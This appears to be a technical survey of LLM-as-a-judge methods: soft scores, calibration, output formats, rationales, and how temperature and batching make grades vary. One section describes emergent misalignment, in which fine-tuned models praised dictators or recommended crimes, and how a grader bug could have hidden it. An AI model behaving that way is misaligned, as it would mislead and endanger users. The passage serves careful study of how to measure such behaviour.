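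The normalization formula printed in TrustJudge applies the exponential function to the probabilities themselves, which may be a notation error. Taken literally, it would flatten the distributions and lower P's score from 3.73 to 3.14 and Q's from 4.20 to 3.24. Anyone reimplementing the method can avoid this by dividing each label's probability by the sum of the probabilities for all labels.

For pairwise comparisons, TrustJudge runs the judge on both orders of the answers and adds up each answer's probabilities before picking a winner. Suppose the judge prefers answer A by 0.55 to 0.40 in one order, and answer B by 0.65 to 0.30 in the other. The usual method records a tie because the two orders give different winners. Adding the probabilities gives A 0.85 and B 1.05, so B wins.

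This removes many contradictions in which A ties with B and B ties with C, but A beats C. The share of five-answer groups with such a contradiction or a circular ranking fell from 24.3% to 6.0% for GPT-4o, and from 54.7% to 17.8% for the smallest Llama model. Agreement with the reference verdicts rose from 78.7% to 81.5% for GPT-4o, though that measure counts a tie as wrong whenever the reference has a winner.

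Wang, Zhang and Choi gave ties half credit and still found a large benefit from combining the two orders first. With three permitted verdicts (better, worse or tied), this raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on RewardBench from 56.7% to 73.1%. A small judge's preference is often much stronger in one order than in the other, and the usual method doesn't account for this difference.

TrustJudge's scoring did not help on mathematics questions, where the average conflict rate across three small judges was 19.4% with hard scores and 19.6% with TrustJudge. This may be because a mathematical answer is usually right or wrong, which leaves less room for fine distinctions.

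TrustJudge did produce better training data. Wang, Song and colleagues trained two small models, one Llama and one Qwen, to prefer the answers that a judge scored higher. In a separate test with GPT-4o as the judge, the Llama model won 24.2% of its comparisons after training on TrustJudge's scores and 20.9% after training on five-point hard scores. The Qwen model won 18.8% and 15.1%, respectively.

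### Why a probability of 0.98 is not 98% confidence

Soft scores are calculated from probabilities, but this does not guarantee that they are calibrated. If a judge is calibrated, then, for example, the verdicts it gives a probability of 0.9 are right 90% of the time. *From Generation to Scoring* (2026) describes a labelling system at LinkedIn that compares the probabilities of YES and NO for each item, and warns that making the two add up to 1 does not calibrate them. LinkedIn can instead tune the cut-off for a YES on data with known labels.

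*Auditing the Judge* (Gulati and Wunder, 2026) shows how far a judge's probabilities can be from its accuracy. Three open models solved mathematics problems and then judged whether their own solutions were correct. When Llama 3.1 8B judged its answers to the difficult MATH set, 68% of its YES probabilities were either at most 0.02 or at least 0.98. If its probabilities had been calibrated, more than 80% of its verdicts would have been right. Its balanced accuracy, which averages the success rates on correct and incorrect solutions, was only 52%, where chance would give 50%. About half of the solutions were correct, so its overall accuracy was also close to 52%.

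The model's probabilities were still useful for ranking solutions. A randomly chosen correct solution had a higher YES probability than a randomly chosen incorrect one about 70% of the time, counting ties as half. For Qwen2.5 7B on easier problems, using the probability instead of the verdict alone raised this figure from 58% to 87%. Soft scores can therefore rank answers well even when they are poor estimates of the chance that an answer is right.

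Before claiming that a score of 0.9 means a 90% chance of being correct, a developer has to check the scores against answers with known labels. Other judges may be better calibrated than small models judging their own mathematics, which is a hard case, but their probabilities need the same check.

### Getting the probabilities in practice

The program first has to find the token that contains the grade, which may not be the first token in the reply. In an example from *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT* (2025), "Score" had a 77% probability as the first token and "3" had only 0.06%, so a soft score from that position would have been meaningless. Explanations cause a similar problem because they contain other numbers, as in "Step 2". *VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score* (2026), a study of judges that assess images and text, therefore looks for "Score:"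 and takes the next digit. Its researchers checked 300 replies by hand and found no errors.

The probability of a label that spans several tokens is harder to compute, because the distribution at the first position covers only the first token. The program has to feed each candidate label into the model in full, as *JET* (2026) describes for longer answers, and multiply the probabilities of its tokens. This is practical for five labels on a model the developer runs, but a 0–100 scale has 101 candidates, and many commercial services do not allow it.

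Services that report probabilities often limit them to the most likely tokens. *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models* (2025) calculated soft scores on a 0–5 scale through OpenAI's interface, which listed only the 20 most likely tokens. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the same limit in *VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score*, where the researchers gave any label missing from the list a probability of 0.00001.

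For a short list of labels, using only the 20 most likely tokens makes little difference. When Gulati and Wunder recalculated their YES probabilities from those tokens alone, their measure of ranking quality changed by less than 0.0001. In the worst case, both verdicts were missing from the top 20 for 7 of 4,883 answers.

The limit can matter more on a 0–100 scale, because 20 tokens cannot include every label and some of the tokens may not be numbers. *Exploring the Potential for Large Language Models to Demonstrate Rational Probabilistic Beliefs* (2025) reports invalid weighted averages because some of the top five tokens were not numbers. The program should keep only valid labels, rescale their probabilities, and record what those probabilities added up to before rescaling. That total shows how far off the average could be. If the kept labels have 97% of the probability and average 80,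 the full average is between 77.6 and 80.6, as long as the missing 3% also belongs to labels from 0 to 100.

Some services return no probabilities. The developer can then run the judge repeatedly at temperature 1 and average the labels, but a precise average takes many runs. For answer P, the average of ten runs has a standard error of 0.31, and reducing that to 0.1 takes about 100 runs.

### A misalignment grader that would have read 85 as 8

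The standard grader for emergent misalignment has all of these issues. Betley and colleagues (2025) discovered the effect when they fine-tuned a model on 6,000 examples of insecure code and it then sometimes praised dictators or recommended crimes in reply to unrelated questions. Their judge, GPT-4o, scored each reply from 0 to 100 for alignment with human values and for coherence. *Position* (2026), a critique of misalignment research, describes its own use of the procedure with GPT-4o mini. The program calculates a soft score from the 20 most probable tokens. A reply counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence.

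Studies filter out incoherent replies because a judge may give gibberish a low alignment score. The prompt reproduced in *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) defines only three points on the coherence scale: 0 for text that makes no sense, 50 for a reply that seems confused and rambling, and 100 for one that shows a clear understanding of the question. Some studies require a score above 50 and others at least 50, so a reply that gets exactly 50, one of the defined points, can pass in one study and fail in another.

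The filter also affects the denominator. In one experiment in *Position*, 918 of 1,200 replies were coherent, and 54 of those were misaligned. The reported rate of 5.9% is a share of the coherent replies, and it would be 4.5% as a share of all replies.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) adapted the grader to an open judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. A check of the judge's output before scoring any replies showed that the first token was almost always a single digit. Calculating the soft score from that token would have turned a coherence score of 85 into 8. Every reply would then have failed the coherence filter without an error message, and the program would have reported a misalignment rate of zero. Without the filter, an alignment score of 95 would have become 9, and even a well-aligned model would have looked misaligned.

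Nadaf avoided this by using constrained decoding with a schema, so that the judge returned each score as a complete number. He also tested the judge on replies with known properties. A misaligned reference reply got 0 for alignment and 85 for coherence, while an aligned one got 95 and 98. This test takes little effort and would have exposed the digit problem immediately.

The drawback was a return to hard scores, which clustered on round numbers. Across 2,100 replies from misaligned models, the alignment scores took only ten values, all multiples of five, and more than 80% of the scores were 20 or 30. The cut-off was "below 30", so replies scoring 20 counted as misaligned and those scoring 30 did not. The reported rate was 27.7%, but a cut-off of "30 or below" would have counted more than 80% of the replies as misaligned.

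This cut-off would still be unreliable with soft scores. If a judge puts 90% of its probability on 30 and 10% on 20, the hard score is 30 and the soft score is 29, so the reply counts as misaligned only under the soft score. A cut-off chosen for one kind of score needs a new check before use with the other.

Nadaf dealt with the clustering by comparing average alignment scores and by relying mainly on a separate measure, the probability the model assigned to misaligned replies. The judge could still detect large effects. When Nadaf blocked certain internal directions during training, the misalignment rate fell from 27.7% to zero and the average alignment score rose by 59.4 points. But the judge's results reversed an expected difference. Models trained on insecure code should have had a higher misalignment rate than models trained on the same code presented as teaching material, but their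 rates were 1.8% to 5.2%, compared with 4.5% to 8.0% for the teaching-material models.

For scores with a cut-off, *Right Order, Wrong Scale* recommends reporting the result at a range of cut-offs. In Nadaf's data, moving the cut-off from 30 to 31 would have revealed the problem.

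## Asking for reasons, and for several grades at once

A judge that returns JSON can give its label before or after its rationale, and swapping the two fields can change the grade. A language model writes from left to right and can't revise what it has written, so the rationale can affect the label only if the rationale comes first. Otherwise, the judge chooses the label from the prompt alone.

If an answer contains a wrong sum, a judge that writes its rationale before its grade may work through the sum, find the mistake and give a 2. If the judge has already written a 5 when it finds the mistake, it can only contradict that grade or understate the mistake.

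In *LLM as a Scorer*, Chen, Chu and Nakayama (2024) had four GPT models rate 25 sets of dialogues for faults such as repetition, from 1 for no issues to 10 for severe ones. One version of GPT-4 gave an average score of 5.34 when it wrote its reasons first and 3.26 when it wrote the score first. Its average was 3.13 when it gave no reasons, which fits the idea that reasons written after the score don't affect it.

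A newer version of GPT-4 behaved differently, averaging 6.74 when it gave only a score and 7.69 when it gave a score followed by reasons. The reasons can't have raised the score because they came after it, but the model read the instruction to "point out the issues" before scoring. Asking for reasons can therefore change the score even when the reasons come last. The experiment had no human ratings, so it doesn't show which order gives better scores.

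Many current judges also reason at length before their visible reply begins. Their label therefore follows some reasoning even when it comes before the rationale in the output, so the order of the two fields should matter less. The visible rationale is a second account of the decision and may not match the reasoning that produced the label.

### Four output formats as training rewards

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, compared output formats by the accuracy of the judgments and their value for training. The judge models checked answers to medical and scientific questions against one criterion at a time. The default format was a rationale followed by true or false. The alternatives were true or false alone, true or false followed by a rationale, and a rating from 0 to 10.

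They trained two small models on the resulting rewards, with either Qwen2.5-3B or GPT-OSS-20B as the judge. A stronger model, GPT-OSS-120B, then graded the trained models on four test sets, which gives 16 comparisons.

Putting the verdict before the rationale produced the best model in 12 of the 16, counting two ties. Nearly all of the benefit came from the weaker judge, Qwen2.5-3B. With that judge, verdict-first training beat rationale-first training by an average of 0.018, on a scale where 1 is a perfect score. With GPT-OSS-20B the average difference was less than 0.001. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a weak judge writes a mistaken rationale and then follows it. But GPT-OSS-20B is also built to reason before it replies, which would make field order less important, and the experiment can't show whether this or its greater strength explains the smaller difference.

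A rerun that used a 7-billion-parameter model as both the judge and the model being trained gave less support for the verdict-first format. That format did better on three test sets by at most 0.009 and worse on the fourth by 0.035.

Zhang and colleagues measured accuracy by comparing the verdicts with the majority vote of three stronger models, not with human judgments. The verdict-first format was the most accurate in five of eight settings. It was also more lenient than the rationale-first format: it recognized more of the criteria that an answer met but missed more of the failures. Its rationales supported its verdicts more often in seven of eight settings, but text written to justify a verdict is likely to support it, so this isn't evidence that the verdicts were right.

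The 0–10 rating gave better training results than true or false in 10 of the 16 comparisons, but it was not consistently more accurate. With GPT-OSS-20B, it was less accurate in all four settings. Ratings produced fewer ties in every setting, which probably explains the better training, because the algorithm compares eight answers to the same question and learns nothing from the comparison if all eight get the same reward.

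However, the rating prompt also put the score before the explanation, whereas the default true-or-false prompt put the answer after it. In a fairer comparison, against the true-or-false prompt that also put the answer first, the rating prompt did better in only 7 of the 16 comparisons, all of them with GPT-OSS-20B. The finer scale therefore seems to have helped only when the judge was strong enough to use it.

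### SAGE and the loss of consistency without rationales

Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, found more benefit from rationales, but they measured consistency instead of accuracy. Their test suite, SAGE, has 650 questions with six answers each. For each question, a judge compares all 15 pairs of answers in both orders, which makes 30 verdicts. In the easy set the answers come from six models of very different ability, and in the hard set they all come from Gemini 2.5 Flash.

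SAGE has two measures:

- Intra-pair instability is the share of pairs for which swapping the two answers changes the verdict. A judge that picks the first answer both times is unstable on that pair.
- Weak total order violation is the smallest number of the 30 verdicts that would have to change to produce a consistent ranking, with ties allowed. If a judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, whatever the order of presentation, its instability on these three pairs is zero. But two verdicts, one for each order of a single pair, must change to break the circle.

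The second measure adds less than it seems to. Every unstable pair needs at least one changed verdict, so there are always at least as many violations as unstable pairs. On the easy set, Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 1.08 unstable pairs and 1.09 violations per question, so circular rankings across several answers added almost nothing to the violation count.

The main experiment asked for an explanation before the verdict, and a second one asked for the verdict alone. These are the instability figures for five of the thirteen judges, with the average for all of them:

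| Judge | Easy, with explanation | Easy, verdict only | Hard, with explanation | Hard, verdict only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.2% | 8.2% | 25.0% | 24.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 15.7% | 12.9% | 46.7% | 34.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 16.4% | 15.2% | 50.2% | 41.7% |
| Qwen3-30B | 16.2% | 18.0% | 41.3% | 64.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 22.1% | 36.4% | 57.3% | 62.5% |
| Average of all thirteen | 14.7% | 16.6% | 41.3% | 43.6% |

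Removing the explanation made ten of the thirteen judges less stable on easy pairs, but only seven on hard pairs. Feng and colleagues conclude that weaker judges depend on explanations while the best can do without them. That fits the results for Llama and Qwen3-30B, but GPT-4o-mini, which is not one of the top models, became more stable without explanations on both sets.

For judges that reason before replying, the second experiment removed only the visible explanation. One of them, DeepSeek-R1, still went from 11.5% to 14.2% on easy pairs, so a visible explanation isn't always redundant.

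In SAGE, more consistent judges tended to be more accurate, although consistency doesn't guarantee accuracy. Across the thirteen judges, the rank correlation between instability and the error rate on questions with known answers was 0.89.

When a judge wrote a rubric once for each question and applied it to every pair, instability fell by 16.1%. This helped more than explanations did on average. Feng and colleagues think that without such a rubric, judges change their criteria from one pair to the next.

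### Why the evidence on rationales conflicts

The experiments by Wang and colleagues on hard and soft scores seem to contradict SAGE. When judges scored answers and the researchers used the soft score, the judges were more accurate without an explanation in 30 of 40 cases. This held even for mathematics and programming, where one would expect an explanation to help most. On those questions, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy with single-answer grading rose from 70.2% to 81.9% when it gave no explanation.

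The same experiments cover two tasks, two ways of reading the score, and both strong and weak judges, so they can show which of these matters. The table gives the change in accuracy on RewardBench, in percentage points, after removing the explanation:

| Task and score | GPT-4o | Average of three small judges |
|---|---|---|
| Grade each answer, hard score | −1.1 | +2.2 |
| Grade each answer, soft score | +0.6 | +8.5 |
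| Choose the better answer, hard verdict | +1.3 | −8.0 |
| Choose the better answer, soft verdict | +1.9 | −10.4 |

Explaining their decisions made small judges worse at grading a single answer but much better at choosing between two, probably because comparing two long texts in a single step is too hard for them. In single-answer grading, the gain from leaving out explanations depends on how the score is read, because explanations narrow the label distribution. For GPT-4o, explanations changed results by no more than two points.

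SAGE uses pairwise comparisons and hard verdicts, so the large losses for some of its weaker judges fit this pattern. Zhang and colleagues' results also fit, since their judges graded one answer at a time. Judge strength matters too, mainly because the choice makes less difference with stronger judges.

### One call for all criteria, or one call each

When a rubric has several criteria, such as accuracy, clarity and tone, a developer can ask for all the grades in one call or make a separate call for each. The usual argument for separate calls is the halo effect, in which an overall impression influences every sub-score. For example, a teacher who admires an essay's argument may also give its grammar a high mark without looking closely. Psychologists described this effect in human ratings more than a century ago.

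When a language model gives several grades in one call, it can see the earlier grades as it writes the later ones, which adds another source of halo effect. Separate calls remove that source, but the judge still reads the whole answer each time, so an overall impression can still affect every grade.

Halo is hard to measure because good answers tend to be good in several ways, so their sub-scores should rise together even without halo. The estimates also depend heavily on the statistical model and the essays. *LLM Judges as Raters* found values of 0.00 to 0.26 for human raters in one analysis and 0.36 to 0.59 for the same people in another.

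The order of the criteria can also affect scores in joint calls. When Xu and colleagues rotated the criteria in prompts that asked for several grades, the order had a statistically significant effect on the scores in 58 of 60 tests. A statistically significant effect can be small, but a criterion's grade shouldn't depend on its place in the list.

Zhang and colleagues found that asking for several grades in one call lowered accuracy in seven of eight settings. The weaker judge became more lenient, especially on criteria in the first two thirds of the list. This also removed much of the training signal. When the weaker judge graded one model's answers to scientific questions, the share of groups in which all eight answers got the same reward rose from 2.6% to 33.8%. GPT-OSS-20B changed much less.

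Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, ran the same comparison with three recent judges that reason before answering: GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The judges gave about 5,000 verdicts in each mode, on nine sets of items with human labels. Joint calls were clearly more accurate in two of the 27 comparisons and clearly less accurate in two. The two modes were within five points of each other in 16, and the other seven were inconclusive.

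Both gains were on essays by English learners, where halo might be expected to reduce accuracy most. Joint grading raised Luna's accuracy from 14.1% to 20.0% and Gemini's from 29.8% to 35.9%. Much of this probably came from less severe grading, since Luna's average moved from 1.28 levels below the human grades to 1.05 below. The human grades may also contain halo, in which case a judge with the same bias would match them more often.

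Although the averages were similar, the two modes produced different verdicts in 24% of cases for Luna, 12% for Gemini and 23% for DeepSeek. Some of that difference is ordinary variation between runs. Switching modes partway through a project means regrading the earlier answers, as changing the scale does.

Grading each criterion in a separate call required 4.9 times as many requests as grading them together, but cost only 1.8 times as much for Luna and Gemini and 1.2 times as much for DeepSeek. Most of the cost was for the text the judges generated, including their reasoning, and they had to work through every criterion either way.

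### PRIMEAPE: rationales and separate calls together

*PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) tested rationales and separate calls in combination. Twelve judges compared 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages on relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality. The measure was macro-F1, which gives equal weight to a judge's performance on each of the three possible verdicts (A, B or tie), however common each verdict is.

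Without rationales, asking for each verdict in a separate call instead of a joint one lowered macro-F1 by only 0.2 points. With a rationale before each verdict, separate calls lowered it by 3.0 points, and all twelve judges did worse. Adding rationales raised macro-F1 by 1.4 points in joint calls and lowered it by 1.5 points in separate calls.

The gain in joint calls was mostly due to more valid verdicts. Three small judges that often gave no usable verdict gained 7.0 points on average, as their share of valid verdicts rose by 10.9 percentage points. The other nine judges lost about half a point on average.

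The halo effect may have done little harm here because the criteria rarely conflicted. The human annotators preferred different answers on different criteria in only 10.2% of comparisons.

The reason rationales hurt in separate calls is less clear. They were twice as long as in joint calls, and a judge that writes at length about a single criterion may find a difference where people see a tie. Truthfulness fits this explanation, since 72% of its human labels were ties and it lost 4.6 points when rationales were added to separate calls. Safety fits less well, because it lost only 1.7 points even though 95% of its labels were ties.

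PRIMEAPE also tested whether a rationale reveals a wrong verdict. People read judges' rationales without seeing the question or the answers, and said which answer each one favoured. When the judge's verdict was wrong, they inferred that same wrong verdict from 87% of the rationales and the correct one from 2%. The rationales were coherent arguments for the wrong verdict, so a reviewer who checks only whether the reasons support the verdict will miss most errors. A verdict counted as wrong if it differed from a single annotator's preference, and some of those preferences are debatable.

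### Choosing a format

A judge that reasons before its visible reply can give the label first and a short rationale after it. The available evidence shows little loss from this order, and the reply still includes the label if it is cut off at its length limit. The same order suits a judge that does not reason beforehand and grades one answer at a time with soft scores, because the developer can read the label distribution before the rationale narrows it. A small judge that has to choose between two answers should write its reasons first.

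With a strong judge, one call for all the criteria is a reasonable default. With a small judge, separate calls are safer, preferably without long rationales. In either case, grading 100 to 200 human-labelled answers with both joint and separate calls is worthwhile. Comparing scores from a shuffled list of criteria with scores from a plain rerun, as for the labels in a rubric, will show whether the order of the criteria matters in joint calls. If it does, separate calls avoid the problem.

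Rationales are still useful for finding out what a judge looked at, but to check a verdict, someone has to compare the rationale's claims with the answer.

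## What temperature 0 does and does not guarantee

Developers usually run a judge at temperature 0 so that the same answer gets the same grade every time. In principle this should work, because greedy decoding makes no random draws and a model's weights don't change between requests, so the same prompt should produce the same logits.

Providers disagree about whether replies repeat at temperature 0. Cohere tells developers in its *Temperature* documentation that this setting "will always yield the same output", while Anthropic warns that it "never guaranteed identical outputs" on its earlier models. The experiments below support Anthropic's position.

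### Why identical requests can produce different probabilities

Computers store most numbers with limited precision, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it adds 1,000 and 4 first, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding the second 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds 4 and 4 first, it gets 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. Real hardware keeps more digits, but a language model performs a very large number of additions for every token.

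The operations that a language model uses to produce text normally add numbers in a fixed order, as long as the server is processing the same set of requests. Varying outputs are often attributed to the graphics processor's many cores, on the grounds that the order of addition depends on which core finishes first. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which the AI company Thinking Machines Lab published in September 2025, argues that this is not the main cause. When the company's researchers multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a graphics processor, the results matched to the last bit.

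But the set of requests keeps changing. A server groups requests from different users into batches, whose size depends on how busy the server is. In a large batch, each core can compute whole sums by itself. In a small batch, this would leave some cores idle, so the software splits each sum among several cores and combines the partial results. Splitting the sums changes the order of addition and therefore the rounding. As a result, other users' requests can slightly change a judge's logits, even though their text is not part of the judge's input. Servers that run on CPUs have the same problem.

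The output can also depend on which machine the provider sends a request to, because the same calculation may give different results on another type of graphics processor or another version of the software.

A provider can also change which model a name refers to. For example, OpenAI routes requests for "gpt-5.6" to a model called gpt-5.6-sol. If a provider redirects such a name to another model, the judge changes even though the developer's code stays the same. Using a fixed model name avoids this, but the provider can still update the software that runs the model.

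Some services let the developer set a seed, a number that makes random draws repeat. Google promises only a "best effort" to return the same reply for a given seed. A seed cannot correct rounding differences, because they change the probabilities and a seed controls only the random draws.

### How a rounding difference reaches the grade

Under greedy decoding, a small error in the logits matters only when two tokens are almost tied. If the two most probable tokens have probabilities p₁ and p₂, the gap between their logits is

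z₁ − z₂ = ln(p₁ / p₂).

The output changes only if the error closes this gap. In the running example, the label 4 has a probability of 0.35 and the label 3 has 0.30, so the gap is 0.154. If rounding can move the gap by up to 0.02, the judge will return 4 every time. If the probabilities were 0.328 and 0.322, the gap would be only 0.018, and the label could change from run to run.

*Safer or Luckier?*, a 2025 study of judges that compare the safety of two replies, found that some judges changed their votes between runs at temperature 0. The paper suggests that a changed vote can mean the two replies are about equally safe in the judge's assessment, so it may not be a defect. It recommends repeating the runs and averaging them.

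A rationale written before the label creates many more opportunities for a near tie. Suppose a judge is about to write that an answer omits a "minor" detail, with "key" almost as probable. After "minor", it gives the label 4 a probability of 0.80. After "key", it gives the label 3 a probability of 0.75. A rounding difference at that one word can change the grade, even though the label distribution would look confident in both runs.

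If each token of a 200-token rationale had a 1 in 1,000 chance of changing, 18% of runs would contain at least one change. Most changes would be harmless, such as "also" instead of "too". But every later token depends on the changed text, so one change can lead to others.

### Fixing the order of addition

Thinking Machines Lab proposes batch-invariant computation as a remedy, which adds the numbers for each request in the same order whatever the batch size. The lab rewrote the three operations in which that order could change: normalization, matrix multiplication and attention, in which the model combines information from earlier tokens.

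For matrix multiplication, the new version uses one fixed procedure for all batch sizes, which is about 20% slower than a standard library. Attention was harder, because the software has to divide a long text among several cores to process it quickly. Software usually chooses the number of pieces according to how many cores are free. The new version instead fixes the length of each piece, so it always divides a text of 1,000 tokens, for example, into three pieces of 256 tokens and one of 232.

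In a test of batch-invariant computation, Qwen3-235B, a large open model, received the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0. With ordinary computation, it produced 80 different replies of 1,000 tokens each, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All the replies were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" as Feynman's birthplace and 8 with "New York City", so most of the variation must have come later. With batch-invariant computation, all 1,000 replies were identical.

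This test measured whether the whole text repeated, which is a much stricter requirement than repeating a grade. A judge could write 80 different rationales and give the same label after each.

The researchers measured the cost in speed with a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, producing 1,000 replies of about 100 tokens each:

| Version | Time |
|---|---|
| Ordinary computation | 26 seconds |
| Batch-invariant, first version | 55 seconds |
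| Batch-invariant, with faster attention | 42 seconds |

The better version took 62% longer than ordinary computation, though the researchers had done little to optimize it. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how the same idea became an option in SGLang, an open-source program for running language models. A developer who runs an open model as the judge can use this option, but only the provider of a commercial judge can make the change.

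### A safety evaluation that left the temperature unset

Rounding becomes a concern only once the judge is running at temperature 0. In *Necessary but Not Sufficient*, Tamba (2026) examined aisev, an open-source program from Japan's AI Safety Institute that runs safety evaluations, using a language model to mark replies as pass or fail. The program called its judge without setting a temperature or a seed, so the provider applied its default temperature of 1.0. For items near the boundary between pass and fail, the verdicts disagreed by up to about 50% over 20 identical runs, which is close to chance when there are only two possible verdicts.

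Tamba then made 690 calls to judges from two providers, at three levels of model capability and with five sampling configurations. Setting the temperature to 0 reduced changes in verdicts but did not eliminate them. Verdicts on one or two of seven borderline items still varied even when Tamba forced greedy decoding by allowing only the most probable token. Because greedy decoding leaves no random choice, the judge's most probable token must have changed between runs.

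Seven borderline items are too few to estimate how often this happens, and Tamba chose them because they were likely to vary. An ordinary test set would contain a much smaller share of such items. Their effect depends on how the developer uses the verdicts. Suppose the judge's verdicts on 10 of 200 items are coin tosses and it always passes the other 190. The overall pass rate will vary with a standard deviation of only 0.8 percentage points. But if a model may be released only when it passes all 200 items, it will qualify in one run out of 1,024 on average.

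Tamba recommends that evaluation programs report, alongside the scores, how often the judge's result changes when it judges the same input again. It is easy to leave the temperature unset, as aisev did. *The Instability of Safety* (2025), a study of whether models refuse harmful requests consistently, ran its main judge at temperature 0 but set no temperature for its second judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, which ran at the default of 1.0. The study discloses this.

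### What temperature does to consistency and accuracy

In the largest recent experiment on this question, raising the temperature from nearly 0 to 1 made judges less consistent but hardly less accurate. Li, Sleem and colleagues (2026), in *The Necessity of Setting Temperature in LLM-as-a-Judge*, used two open models as judges, Qwen3-Next-80B and Gemma-3-27B. The judges compared answers to 350 questions from MT-Bench and 150 from MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions. Each judge used three methods (choosing between two answers, grading them separately, and grading them with a reference answer), with and without step-by-step reasoning, and repeated every judgment ten times.

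These are averages over the 24 combinations of judge, task, prompt and question set. Consistency is the share of consecutive runs with the same verdict. Agreement is the share of verdicts that match human preferences on MT-Bench, or the verdicts of GPT-5.4 on MMLU-Pro:

| Temperature | Consistency | Agreement | Unreadable replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.59 | 3% |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.58 | 3% |
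| 3 | 0.72 | 0.54 | 13% |

A temperature of 3 is far higher than people normally use. Between 0.01 and 1, agreement fell in 12 of the 24 combinations, stayed the same in 10 and rose in 2. The largest fall was 0.06.

Step-by-step reasoning made the judges less consistent at a temperature of 0.01 in all 12 comparisons. When Qwen graded answers to MMLU-Pro questions one at a time, its consistency was 0.94 without reasoning and 0.83 with it. Unreadable replies may explain some of that drop, since 17% of the replies with reasoning had no usable verdict. But Gemma's consistency also fell in the same test, from 0.98 to 0.91, and it had no unreadable replies. This fits the idea that a longer text before the label gives small differences more chances to change the label.

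A temperature of 0.01 should behave much like temperature 0. It differs from greedy decoding only when the most probable tokens are nearly tied. If one token is 1% more probable than another, for example, the less probable one appears about 27% of the time.

Temperature affects repeatability more in some models than in others. *Same Input, Different Scores* (Lau, 2026) had five judge models score answers from a company's chatbot ten times each at temperatures 0 and 1. Lowering the temperature removed nearly all of the variation for Gemini 2.5 Flash and some of it for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. It made little difference for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and Haiku's completeness scores varied more at temperature 0. Average scores were similar at both temperatures. The program sometimes recorded a wrong score when a reply was in the wrong format, so part of the variation may have come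 from parsing.

Temperature may also have little effect on a ranking when the differences in quality are large. *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026) tested a judge on 30 replies with three widely spaced levels of sycophancy, or excessive agreement with the user. The judge scored each reply five times at each temperature. The average standard deviation of a reply's scores rose from 0.07 at temperature 0 to 0.59 at 0.5 and 1.01 at 1. The rank correlation between the replies' average scores and their true levels stayed at about 0.88, but averaging five scores removes much of the noise. A single score at temperature 1 would probably have ranked the replies less well.

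*Can You Trust LLM Judgments?* (2024) concluded that the best temperature depends on the model and the task. One of its small judges had a reliability on MT-Bench of 0.462 at temperature 1, 0.618 at 0.75 and 0.476 at 0.5. The sharp peak at 0.75 has no obvious explanation and may be chance, so it is not a good reason to tune the temperature for each task.

### Rating Roulette and the value of several rationales

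In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) tested how consistently judges repeat their verdicts and whether turning off sampling makes them more accurate. Each of three judges assessed every item three times with the same settings. On SummaC, the judges decided whether a summary was consistent with its source article. On MT-Bench, they chose the better of two chatbots' answers or declared a tie.

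The measure of repeatability was Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected statistic similar to kappa that works for more than two sets of grades. A value of 0.8 is a common threshold for good agreement. The last three columns show balanced accuracy on SummaC:

| Judge | Alpha, SummaC | Alpha, MT-Bench | One sampled run | Majority of three | No sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.326 | 0.265 | 59.1% | 61.4% | 58.4% |
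| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 0.628 | 0.507 | 69.8% | 72.3% | 69.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.788 | 0.563 | 79.4% | 80.6% | 79.2% |

Even Qwen3-32B, the most consistent judge, gave the same verdict in all three MT-Bench runs only 61.3% of the time. Using up to ten runs instead of three did not significantly change the measured repeatability.

In Haldar and Hockenmaier's table, turning off sampling lowered a judge's accuracy by 0.2 to 0.7 points compared with one sampled run, which is no more than about the ordinary variation between runs. A majority vote over three sampled runs had a clearer advantage over one run without sampling, of 1.4 to 3.0 points, but required three times as many calls. These results support a narrower conclusion than the paper's claim that turning off sampling hurts a judge's agreement with people.

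Voting across sampled runs adds little when a judge outputs only a label. Temperature doesn't change the order of the probabilities, so with enough runs the most common label will be the one that greedy decoding picks in a single run.

When a judge writes a rationale before its score, greedy decoding can return a different score from the one that sampling returns most often. Suppose a judge has a 40% chance of beginning its rationale with praise, and then gives a 4. It has a 30% chance of beginning with a missing fact and a 30% chance of beginning with a weak example, and in both cases it gives a 3. Greedy decoding always begins with praise, so it returns 4 on every run. Yet 60% of sampled runs return 3, and a majority vote over them will usually return 3 as well.

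### Models that no longer accept a temperature

On many recent models, developers can no longer choose temperature 0. Anthropic's service returns an error for any temperature other than the default on Claude Opus 4.7 and later Opus models. Anthropic also tells developers to omit the setting for Claude Fable 5.2. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, developers must omit the temperature unless they turn reasoning off, which is impossible on GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol. Google has deprecated the setting for its newest Flash and Flash-Lite models.

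| Model | Custom temperature | Main control that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 and later | Causes an error | Effort |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | Not supported | Reasoning effort |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Only with reasoning off | Reasoning effort, including none |
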